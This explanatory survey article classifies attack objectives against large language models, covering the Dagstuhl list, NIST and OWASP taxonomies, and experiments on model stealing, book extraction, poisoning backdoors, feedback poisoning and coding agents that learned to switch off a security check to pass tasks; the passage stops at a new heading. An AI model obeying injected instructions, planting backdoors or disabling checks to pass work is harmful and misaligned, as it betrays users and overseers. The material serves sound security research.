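# Attack objectives against large language models: what attackers seek and how their aims are classified

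## The question and the six objectives listed at Dagstuhl

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies now connect them to email, documents and code, which gives people different reasons to attack them. One attacker may want a free copy of an expensive model, while another may want the model to give other users a false answer.

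An *attack objective* is the result an attacker wants from a model or the system around it. In October 2023, five researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, asked what those objectives could be and listed six. Their list is a convenient place to start because it is short and they gave reasons for each entry and doubts about some.

### How developers build a model and where attackers can interfere

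Developers first pre-train a model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another) so that its predictions improve. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller, selected material, often with people rating its answers so that the developer can reward the better ones. Fine-tuning includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules.

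The finished model then goes into a larger system, with a chat window, filters and perhaps web search. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. In an agent, the model chooses actions, such as sending email or running code, and carries them out with tools.

An attacker can interfere at each of these points. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen material in the training data to change a model's behaviour. This can plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Other attacks require only the finished model. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to produce output that its safety training or its operator's rules forbid. In prompt injection, an attacker gets a model to treat the attacker's text as instructions; the injection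 is indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads. By querying a model, an attacker may also recover its parameters or copy its abilities (model extraction), or get it to reproduce passages of its training text (training data extraction). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of these weaknesses to the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel.

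### Objective, technique and motive

Suppose a company's assistant reads incoming mail and can send messages. An attacker sends the company an email containing an instruction, invisible to human readers, to forward a confidential file. The assistant forwards it, and the attacker sells the file to a competitor. The attacker's technique is the hidden instruction, a form of indirect prompt injection. The objective is to obtain the file, and the motive is money.

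Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The same kind of hidden line could make the assistant misreport the terms of a contract. An attacker could get the same file with a stolen password, or want it out of curiosity. This is why Vassilev and colleagues list some techniques several times in their chart of attacks. They sort objectives first by which property of the system the attacker violates: availability (the system works when people need it), integrity (it does what it should) or privacy (it keeps information confidential). Forwarding the file breaches privacy, and misreporting the contract breaches integrity.

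### The seminar

Seminar 23431, held from 22 to 27 October 2023, dealt with artificial intelligence in network attack and defence. The seminar's web page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Network Attack Detection and Defense*, lists four working groups, whose topics the organisers had partly collected in advance and settled on the first day. Hervé Debar, Sven Dietrich, Pavel Laskov, Emil Lupu and Eirini Ntoutsi formed the group on the security of language models and used ChatGPT, then less than a year old, as their concrete case. Their text first appeared in 2024 in a report by Dietrich, Kargl and colleagues, also titled *Network Attack Detection and Defense*, which published the findings of all four groups. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) then revised the chapter as *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models* and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in December of that year. They kept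 the six objectives unchanged, but added retrieval from outside sources to their account of how data reaches a model and dropped a remark that they knew of no security analysis of the transformer, the network design behind these models.

Earlier research on attacks against machine learning mostly concerned classifiers, where the attacker's objective was obvious: to get a wrong label. For example, an attacker would alter a picture of a road sign so slightly that a person still saw the same sign, but the program assigned it to a different class. A language model has no fixed set of labels and answers questions on almost anything. Debar and colleagues concluded that the older objectives needed to be reconsidered, because some might not be feasible against such a model and others might be plausible.

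### The six objectives

The first objective is *stealing the model*. Most attackers lack the computing power and data to train a model, so stealing one is an attractive alternative. The authors are more concerned that a thief who can alter the stolen copy can use it to pursue other objectives on the list. They do not distinguish between taking a model's parameters and imitating its behavior, though the costs may be very different. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

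In a *denial of service*, the attacker wants to keep the model from answering in time. Debar and colleagues give little weight to the obvious version, an attack on the web page where people type their prompts, because it would resemble an attack on any other website. They describe a more advanced form, in which an input makes the model itself fail. Ordinary network defences would probably miss such an input because it would look like a normal query.

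*Privacy-related attacks* manipulate the model into disclosing the sensitive information that its training data almost certainly contains. This wording covers only training data. The assistant in the email example had access to the stolen file, but the file was not part of its training data. Read literally, the list omits this theft, even though the authors had added outside data sources to their own account by December 2024. Vassilev and colleagues define a privacy compromise broadly enough to cover both cases.

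The other objectives concern the model's answers. An attacker who seeks *systematic bias* wants to slant the responses to all questions. One who seeks *falsified output* wants a specific slanted or false response to a specific query. One who seeks *model degeneration* has no particular answer in mind and wants the responses to become gradually less accurate than they were after the initial training.

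Debar and colleagues call systematic bias a large attack surface because people use language models for so many things. But they also give a reason to doubt that an attacker could cause it by poisoning web pages used for training. Training sets are so large that the poisoned part will probably stay small, which makes it hard to damage a model universally, though attacks on specific contexts remain feasible. If so, poisoned web pages are better suited to falsifying output than to creating systematic bias. Fine-tuning is a likelier place to introduce a slant everywhere, since the datasets are smaller, and in the seminar report the group also mentioned compromising the reward system. Their argument about web pages holds only if the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data, which only experiments can establish.

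The paper suggests that an attacker might cause model degeneration through prolonged interaction with a model whose developer learns from user feedback. This could work only if the developer trains on those conversations. The paper quotes OpenAI's policy, which allows the company to train on what individual users type unless they opt out, and notes that outsiders can learn little about which conversations it uses. It also asks whether feedback loops could make a model drift from its original state, but leaves the question open. It therefore lists degeneration as a possible objective, without evidence that anyone has achieved it.

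They are most openly doubtful about falsified output. They accept biased answers as a known problem, but write that "completely controlling model outputs through adversarial means has yet to be demonstrated". The word "completely" matters because the same paper cites research that shows partial control. In that research, a name in the prompt, such as "Joe Biden", can trigger a poisoned model to produce a wrong classification or a string of single characters, so the attacker can choose when to alter the output. Later experiments have tested how much further such control goes.

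### Thompson's compiler

To illustrate the impact of these attacks, the group compared a model that writes code to a malicious compiler. A compiler translates the source code people write into the binary that machines run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to corrupt one in two steps. The first change made the compiler recognise the Unix login program and mistranslate it, so that the compiled program accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this change, so the second made the compiler recognise its own source code and reinsert both changes whenever someone compiled it. After one such compilation, Thompson could delete both changes from the source, and the binary would still corrupt each new version of the compiler. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust”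 Compiler*, dates the lecture behind the article to October 1983 and treats it as an early discussion of supply-chain security, which deals with the danger that a tool or component from someone else arrives already compromised.

Debar and colleagues imagine a language model in the compiler's place, systematically writing vulnerable or backdoored code. A corrupted compiler inserts the same backdoor every time, but they suggest that a model might use its vast knowledge to produce far more complex ones. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, argues that planted behaviour is also harder to detect in a model, because it is spread across the parameters, whereas an analyst can take a compiler's binary apart and find the offending instructions. The behaviour may appear only when the input contains a certain copyright header, and a programmer who notices it may mistake it for one of the model's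 ordinary errors.

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) had already demonstrated a similar attack in *You Autocomplete Me*, three years before the seminar. They poisoned the training data of code-completion models with a few specially written files, which steered the models towards insecure suggestions. They could also target the files of a particular developer or repository. The attack made insecure suggestions much more likely but did not dictate the output, so the Dagstuhl group's sentence about complete control still holds.

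The Dagstuhl example has no counterpart to Thompson's second step, the self-reinsertion, because a model that writes bad code does not corrupt the next model by doing so. Roesner and Kohno (2026) demonstrated a counterpart in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. They studied three coding agents that score themselves on test tasks and then rewrite their own instructions or software, and they added tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a security check on web connections. In one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, later versions frequently switched the check off in neutral tasks too, and the contamination often survived further rounds on clean tasks. The method is much less dependable than Thompson's. With another agent, it worked only after the researchers had changed one of the agent's internal prompts, which a real attacker could not have done.

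### What the group set aside

Debar and colleagues explain two of their exclusions. They did not count attacks on software bugs in language models as a new objective, because such attacks raise the same issues as in any other program. They also excluded the use of language models to produce malware or carry out cyberattacks, reasoning that a model mostly speeds up such work, as it does legitimate work. The seminar's division of labour may also have played a part, since Dietrich and colleagues report that another working group studied AI as a means of attack and left out attacks on AI itself.

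The six objectives do not include jailbreaking, and the paper does not explain why. It mentions evading safety training several times, and its conclusion names this alongside biased output as a purpose of compromising a model. Manipulated prompts appear in the paper's account of the supply chain, which covers how an attacker could tamper with the data and components behind a model. Poisoned training data and poisoned feedback change the model permanently, while a manipulated prompt affects a single session unless the developer later trains on that conversation.

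This is sensible as a catalogue of techniques, but the six objectives don't cover someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for making a weapon. That person wants the forbidden answer itself, and is not stealing the model, degrading it or seeking anyone's private data. The case doesn't fit under falsified output either, even though the attacker gets a desired response, because that objective was meant for answers that mislead users. Here the attacker is the user and wants the answer to be true. The gap probably follows from the decision to leave out malicious use, which gave less reason to list getting round the restrictions on harmful uses as a separate objective. The Dagstuhl paper cites earlier editions of the NIST taxonomy. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues call this objective misuse enablement, meaning that an attacker gets round the restrictions that a system's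 owner has placed on its use.

### Discussion as evidence

Five specialists talking for part of a week can work out which aims make sense, given how developers build and deploy these models, but not how often anyone pursues those aims or how often an attempt succeeds. Debar and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They describe their considerations as "exemplary", meaning that the list gives examples and is not meant to be complete, and they concede that some of the vulnerabilities they discussed may be only hypothetical. They still take the flurry of articles on attacks in security conferences and journals as a sign that the concerns are well founded. Those articles are fair evidence that attacks are feasible, but they provide little evidence about whether criminals or spies want to carry them out.

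The group that studied AI-driven attacks rated eight kinds of attack for complexity, chance of success and impact, but the language-model group gave no ratings. It listed as open questions how much time or poisoned data an attack would take, and whether attacks would scale up to something like ChatGPT or work only on toy problems. Answers would help greatly in judging whether a plausible objective is worth an attacker's effort. The seminar offered even less on motive. In his keynote, Laskov observed that several thousand papers on AI security had left the possible economic motivation behind the attacks an open question.

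## How expert bodies and surveys have classified objectives since

Later classifications differ from the Dagstuhl list partly because their makers had other purposes. NIST wanted a common vocabulary for standards and guidance, while the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, wanted to tell developers which weaknesses matter most. Academics have mostly tried to organize a literature that now includes hundreds of papers. As a result, the same attack can count as a breach of privacy in one scheme and as excessive use of computing resources in another.

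### NIST's four goals and four capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI, such as programs that classify images, by three properties, which are availability, integrity and privacy. For generative AI they add misuse enablement, which fills the gap that the Dagstuhl group left. NIST called this fourth goal "abuse" in the previous edition, and the word is still among the keywords of the March 2025 edition.

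The definitions are broader than the names suggest. In an *availability breakdown*, the attacker disrupts other users' timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. A planted instruction that forbids an assistant to use its search tool counts, even if the system keeps running. In an *integrity violation*, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants, such as a false summary or a recommendation for a fraudulent product. Hijacking an agent to carry out the attacker's task is also an integrity violation. A *privacy compromise* is unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information in the system, including the training data, the model's parameters and design, and any documents it can consult.

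In *misuse enablement*, an attacker gets around technical restrictions, such as safety training or the system prompt (the instructions an operator places before every conversation). Vassilev and colleagues don't specify the forbidden uses. They reason that restrictions vary from model to model, but the ways around them are often the same for different kinds of misuse, so one category can cover them all. The attacker is typically the system's own user, and many of the restrictions exist to protect other people. In an indirect prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

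The taxonomy pairs these goals with four capabilities, meaning what the attacker controls. An attacker with *training data control* can insert or change some of the material a model learns from. One with *query access* can send the model inputs, as any customer can. *Resource control* lets the attacker alter a web page or document that the model will read while it works. *Model control* lets the attacker change the model's parameters, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the developer has released them.

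Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four goals because the same access can serve different ends. Someone who controls a web page could make an assistant run a slow, pointless task before it answers, omit a source from its summaries, or send the reader's private data to an outside address. Attackers can also pursue a single goal in several ways. Someone who wants a model without restrictions could write a jailbreak with only query access, fine-tune away the refusals with model control, or use training data control to plant a phrase that removes the restrictions for anyone who types it.

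The goals can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe one attack, in which the model gathers information about its user and then leaks it, as a mix of integrity and privacy violations. Their index also lists supply chain attacks beside the four goals, although that heading describes where an attacker gets in rather than what the attacker wants. The goals are most useful for recording what the victim loses, whatever the attacker's motive.

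### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP first released its Top 10 for LLM Applications in 2023, and security teams use it as a checklist when they examine a product, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The 2023 edition, *LLM Top 10 2023-24*, partly overlapped with the Dagstuhl list. It has separate entries for model theft, model denial of service and sensitive information disclosure. It also has an entry for overreliance, which OWASP (2023) describes as people or systems depending too heavily on a model without oversight.

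In the 2025 edition, OWASP brought model theft and denial of service together under *unbounded consumption* and had an entry for misinformation in place of overreliance. It also added system prompt leakage, as well as weaknesses in the databases that retrieval systems search. OWASP (2026) published the next edition on 3 August 2026. It kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them, and renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" to cover any background material that an attacker can read back. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

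1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

These entries are different kinds of thing. Prompt injection is a technique, while disclosure of sensitive information is a result that an attacker may want but that a user's carelessness can also cause. Excessive agency is a design fault. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing company Citadelo, gives the example of an email-summarising tool that needs permission to read messages but is also allowed to send them. Misinformation requires no attacker, since a model can invent plausible falsehoods on its own.

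The company assistant that forwarded a confidential file would therefore appear on the list three times, under prompt injection (the technique), information disclosure (the result) and excessive agency (the reason the assistant could send the file without asking anyone). This overlap helps developers, who can fix the permissions even if they can't prevent the injection. But it also means that rank on the list doesn't measure how much attackers want something.

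The explanations for the largest rises in OWASP's 2026 ranking do not imply that attackers had changed their aims. Excessive agency went from sixth place to third as companies gave models more tools. Unbounded consumption went from tenth to sixth, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP attributed this to the resources and costs required to deal with it. OWASP based the ranking on incident records and a community vote, which counted for more.

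The list includes one aim that the Dagstuhl group did not mention. In a *denial of wallet* attack, described in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an attacker floods a service that pays for computing by use with requests, to run up a ruinous bill for the victim. NIST's definition of an availability breakdown fits this attack poorly, because the service may keep answering other users throughout.

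In December 2025 OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers autonomous systems. The main list still includes many of the same dangers, and OWASP (2026) expanded the cross-references between the two lists. Steve Wilson, who founded the main list, attributed the change of emphasis to the move from models that generate content to agents that act on their own.

### What the research literature covers

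Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built a taxonomy from 932 papers on attacks and defences from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They used a language model to extract the attacks from each paper and checked samples by hand. They included only attacks on finished models, which excludes data poisoning and other attacks during training.

Of its 507 entries, 316 concern jailbreaking, 47 prompt injection, 35 information disclosure and 26 service disruption. These figures depend partly on how finely the researchers divided each subject, and 106 of the entries are placeholders they wrote for attacks that no paper in their collection mentioned. The number of papers is a better measure of attention, and the order is the same, with 712 papers mentioning jailbreaking attacks, 192 prompt injection, 55 information disclosure and 49 service disruption. A paper can count more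 than once. Jailbreaking may be popular partly because a researcher can try it on almost any chatbot and see at once whether the model refuses.

Iyer and colleagues also sorted the entries by the attacker's target. They used STRIDE, an older scheme for software threats, and classed bypassing safety training as tampering, STRIDE's name for a violation of integrity. This placed jailbreaking under one of the classic three properties, whereas NIST had created a new goal for it. They counted an attack as safety bypass if it succeeds through harmful output, and as hijacking of systems and tools if it requires the model to take an action. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, safety bypass fell from 92% to 74% of distinct attacks, while hijacking grew from 5% to 16%.

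Their scheme handles thefts like the one in the email example inconsistently. Of the 49 entries they list for indirect injection, 45 are under hijacking, four under service disruption and none under information theft. Yet they say that two benchmarks (standard sets of tests), InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover information theft by indirect injection. They probably counted such thefts as hijacking, because an agent has to act to send a file out. If so, the hijacking share includes an unknown number of attacks meant only to get data.

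In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) divided a system's life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, and named eight properties for defenders to protect. To confidentiality, integrity and availability they added safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and *agency control*, which means that a model cannot exceed its user's intentions, its permissions or its organisation's policy. Under this scheme, jailbreaking a chatbot violates safety and hijacking an agent violates agency control.

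The longer list separates aims that NIST combines, but its entries overlap. For example, disclosing training data can violate both confidentiality and privacy. Natanzi and Tang accept the overlap because real attacks often combine several methods. In their example, an attacker uses unusual characters to hide instructions in a document, and these make the model reveal its system prompt and use a tool that has too many permissions.

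### The second Dagstuhl seminar

Two members of the 2023 group, Laskov and Lupu, helped organise a second seminar, number 25461, in November 2025. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports the findings of the seminar's six working groups. None of the groups revised the six objectives, but two proposed other ways to divide the subject.

The Dagstuhl group on benchmarks distinguished safety from security. Safety includes whether a model refuses to produce hate speech or to explain or carry out dangerous practices. Attackers often bypass these refusals with jailbreaks or direct prompt injection. Security concerns whether someone can hijack the model or application into destructive behaviour, such as leaking or deleting information, typically through indirect injection. This distinction resembles Iyer and colleagues' rule, but the two can lead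 to different classifications. If a user jailbreaks an agent into carrying out a dangerous procedure, the Dagstuhl group would call this a safety failure, whereas Iyer and colleagues would class it as hijacking because the model has to act.

The group on attack surfaces included Lupu and Hyrum Anderson, one of the NIST taxonomy's authors. It proposed starting from business impact. A company would first identify its critical assets and the consequences if they were compromised, then work back to the weaknesses that could lead there. Next it would describe the possible sources of harm, from states to insiders and people who cause harm by accident. Finally, it would score each scenario by likelihood and severity. The group suggested using the easiest path to judge which objectives an adversary is most likely to pursue, and all feasible paths together to judge total exposure.

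This comes closer than the 2023 list to addressing what an attacker would gain, because that depends on what a particular system holds or can do. A chatbot that recommends films and an assistant that approves payments may run on the same model but offer an attacker different gains. Still, damage to the victim is a poor guide to the attacker's profit, since a prank can seriously harm a company without earning the prankster anything. The group noted that researchers had given too little attention to motivation and effort, and it outlined its method without working through a case.

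A third group, which worked on privacy, corrected an omission in the 2023 list. The group considered training data, secrets in prompts, and the theft of files that an agent can reach.

### How the categories correspond

The table lists the six Dagstuhl objectives, misuse enablement and hijacked agent actions beside the nearest NIST goals and OWASP categories. These matches are interpretations, and neither NIST nor OWASP made them.

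| Objective | NIST goal (2025) | Nearest OWASP categories (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | Privacy compromise | Unbounded consumption, if the thief copies it through queries |
| Denial of service | Availability breakdown | Unbounded consumption |
| Privacy-related attacks | Privacy compromise | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure |
| Systematic bias | Integrity violation | Data and model poisoning; misinformation |
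| Model degeneration | Integrity violation, or availability breakdown if the answers become useless | Data and model poisoning |
| Falsified output | Integrity violation | Misinformation; prompt injection; data and model poisoning |
| Misuse enablement | Misuse enablement | Prompt injection |
| Hijacked agent actions | Integrity violation, often together with privacy compromise | Excessive agency; prompt injection |

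NIST nearly merges the three Dagstuhl objectives that concern a model's answers, which loses the distinction between falsifying one answer and slanting all of them. OWASP's categories don't correspond one-to-one with the Dagstuhl objectives, because several of the categories describe the attacker's method or the developer's mistake rather than the attacker's aim.

### Model theft in three schemes

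Debar and colleagues made model theft a separate objective because training a model costs so much. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a privacy compromise, since a model's parameters and design are proprietary information. That classification fits well when an attacker uses queries to recover part of the parameters, but less well for distillation. In distillation, the copy is trained on answers that a paying customer is entitled to receive, and the imitator may never learn anything about the original's parameters.

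OWASP's 2023 entry on model theft covered unauthorised access to a proprietary model as well as copying and removing it. In the 2025 edition, OWASP moved much of this entry to unbounded consumption, which explicitly includes both extraction through queries and the training of an imitation, although Real Python describes that edition as having dropped model theft. The unbounded consumption entry still covered cloning in 2026. OWASP groups disrupting a service, draining its owner's money and cloning its model because all three depend on a failure to limit how much people can use the service, so a cap on requests helps against all of them.

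This grouping is odd as an account of what attackers want. It combines flooding a service to stop it with copying a model, which requires the service to keep answering. The category also has no obvious place for someone who steals the parameter file with a stolen password and never queries the model. OWASP's 2023 definition covered such theft, as does the Dagstuhl objective. NIST's definition of a privacy compromise would cover it too, but Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which using a stolen password does not.

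### Is jailbreaking an objective or a means?

Vassilev and colleagues call the goal misuse enablement and treat jailbreaking as a technique for achieving it. Natanzi and Tang are less definite, writing that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection". Whether jailbreaking is an objective or a means affects how to interpret counts of research papers. Most of the literature concerns a single aim if jailbreaking is an objective, but if it is a means, hundreds of papers have studied how to get past a model's restrictions, often without specifying what an attacker would do afterward.

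Some people do want only to break a model's rules. At the second Dagstuhl seminar, Kathrin Grosse of IBM Research reported that about a third of end users admitted to jailbreaking their chatbots, out of play and curiosity about the technology's limits. The same could be true of someone who plants a phrase that unlocks a model for any request, since that person need not have a particular request in mind. NIST also has a practical reason for using a single category, which is that developers can study and block the common ways around a restriction without predicting every misuse.

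A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapon instructions would have the same aim if the model gave them freely. Whether the request requires a jailbreak depends on the owner's rules, so the same question may be an attack on one model and ordinary use of another. Jailbreaks also serve other goals. Vassilev and colleagues list them among the techniques for integrity attacks, where a third party uses one to replace the system prompt with malicious instructions. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that yields only forbidden text in a plain chatbot can become a command to send files or run code in a connected agent.

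The case for calling jailbreaking a means is stronger, although NIST's separate goal of misuse enablement remains useful. Misuse enablement is an intermediate result that many attackers need and a few want for its own sake. The category is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a model's restrictions hold. Estimating the harm also requires knowing what the user wanted and whether the same answer was available from a search engine or an unrestricted model.

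## What experiments show attackers can achieve

Debar and colleagues left open how much time or poisoned data an attack would take, and whether attacks would work on a model as large as ChatGPT. Researchers have since tested most of the objectives, several of them on commercial models. These experiments show that someone with a certain kind of access can reach an objective. Sometimes an ordinary account is enough, but some attacks require the ability to add documents to a model's training data. The experiments don't show that anyone outside the laboratory has tried these attacks or would want to.

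### Stealing the model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the widths of five OpenAI models and the last layer of two of them, using only the API available to paying customers.

The attack exploits the last step in choosing a token (a word or word fragment). By then the model has condensed the text so far into a hidden vector *g* of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row of *h* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying *W* by *g* gives every token a score, *z* = *Wg*, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Vocabularies are much larger than widths. The 65-billion-parameter model in Meta's first Llama series has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 scores.

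Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four words. The attacker sends three prompts, which produce the hidden vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0). The score for "rain" after the first prompt is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

| Word | Row in the last layer (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
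| tea | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| rain | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the scores, but can work out from them that the third column is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two columns. The rank of a table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the width of the model. In general, *n* prompts give a table *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors. Its rank cannot exceed the model's width *h*, and it reaches *h* once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts.

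The scores also reveal the last layer, up to a linear change. The first two columns of scores give the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0) for the four words. These are the secret rows multiplied by an unknown matrix *G*, whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't remove *G*, because a model with the last layer *WG* and hidden vectors *G*⁻¹*g* would produce the same scores. But linear relations between words survive, so "tea" is the sum of "cat" and "dog" in both the stolen and the secret rows.

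Real scores contain rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which additional independent directions became negligible. For GPT-2 Small, this gave a width of 757 instead of the official 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the full list of scores. Finding the widths of the older models ada and babbage (1,024 and 2,048) cost $1 and $2, and recovering their last layers cost $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering the last layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed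 the widths. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

This is still very far from copying a model. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, the last layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, because those layers are not simple multiplications. Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) still described attacks on large models as stealing isolated components, and developed theory only for much simpler models. A thief who can't afford to train a model gains nothing usable from a stolen last layer. Distillation is a more promising route to the first Dagstuhl objective.

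### Extracting training data

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text by sending it simple, repetitive prompts. They counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched text that the developer had probably used for training. The prompts were unrelated to the passages that came out, so an attacker would not need to know any of the text beforehand but could not easily choose which passages to extract.

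Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, went after particular texts. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book had come out in order and nearly word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

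| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost of the continuation requests | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

These are the best single runs, with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most other attempts produced far less, usually no more than 10% of a book. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and could not extract it from any of the four models. They notified the companies 90 days before publishing, and the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

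The experiment shows that safeguards on commercial products do not reliably stop models from reproducing memorised text. It is weaker evidence that attackers can extract the sensitive information Debar and colleagues had in mind. A famous novel is widely copied online and its first sentence is easy to look up, whereas a private letter may occur once in the training data and the attacker may not know how it begins. Readers have little reason to spend $120 on extracting an imperfect copy of Harry Potter. Copyright holders have more reason to try, because two US courts that found training can be fair use noted that the authors suing had not shown substantial copying in the models' output.

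### Poisoning the training data

Debar and colleagues doubted that poisoned web pages could damage a model universally, because they would make up such a small part of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Most of the larger models received proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase but write normally otherwise.

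The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. By comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a typical training set.

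Keeping an attacker's share of the training data small therefore gives little protection against backdoors. It may still protect against systematic bias, which this experiment did not test. A backdoor depends on a phrase that rarely occurs elsewhere, so little in the clean text contradicts it. An attacker who wants to slant all of a model's answers has to outweigh the rest of the training text on each subject, and the number of documents needed may well grow with the training set.

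The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning. They also trained a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model eventually switched almost every time, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not test whether either backdoor would survive the safety training given to commercial models, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

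### Changing a model through feedback

The Dagstuhl paper suggested that users might degrade a model through prolonged interaction if its developer trains on their feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated such an attack on two open models with about 7 billion parameters. Their attacker could write prompts and vote answers up or down, like any user, but could not write the answers. The attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then voted for the false one. The researchers trained the model on 200 of these votes mixed with 1,800 pieces of ordinary feedback.

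One false statement concerned an invented animal called a wag. In multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for the false answer rose from 5% to as much as 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to about 81%. As with poisoned documents, the number of malicious votes mattered more than their share, and 100 malicious votes still had a strong effect among 10,000 ordinary ones.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked open-ended questions about the wag or the news, it gave the same answers as before training. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after the original 200 votes. The researchers attribute the difference to what the model had learned earlier. It could already produce the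 insecure pattern, so the attack only had to make that pattern more likely, while the invented animal contradicted its earlier training.

This experiment answers part of the Dagstuhl question by showing that feedback from an ordinary user can change a model for everyone if the developer trains on it unfiltered. The attack produced falsified output and a bias towards insecure code. It is not evidence of model degeneration, because scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, which suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Whether the attack would work on a commercial service depends on how the company selects and filters feedback.

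### Slanting answers without changing the model

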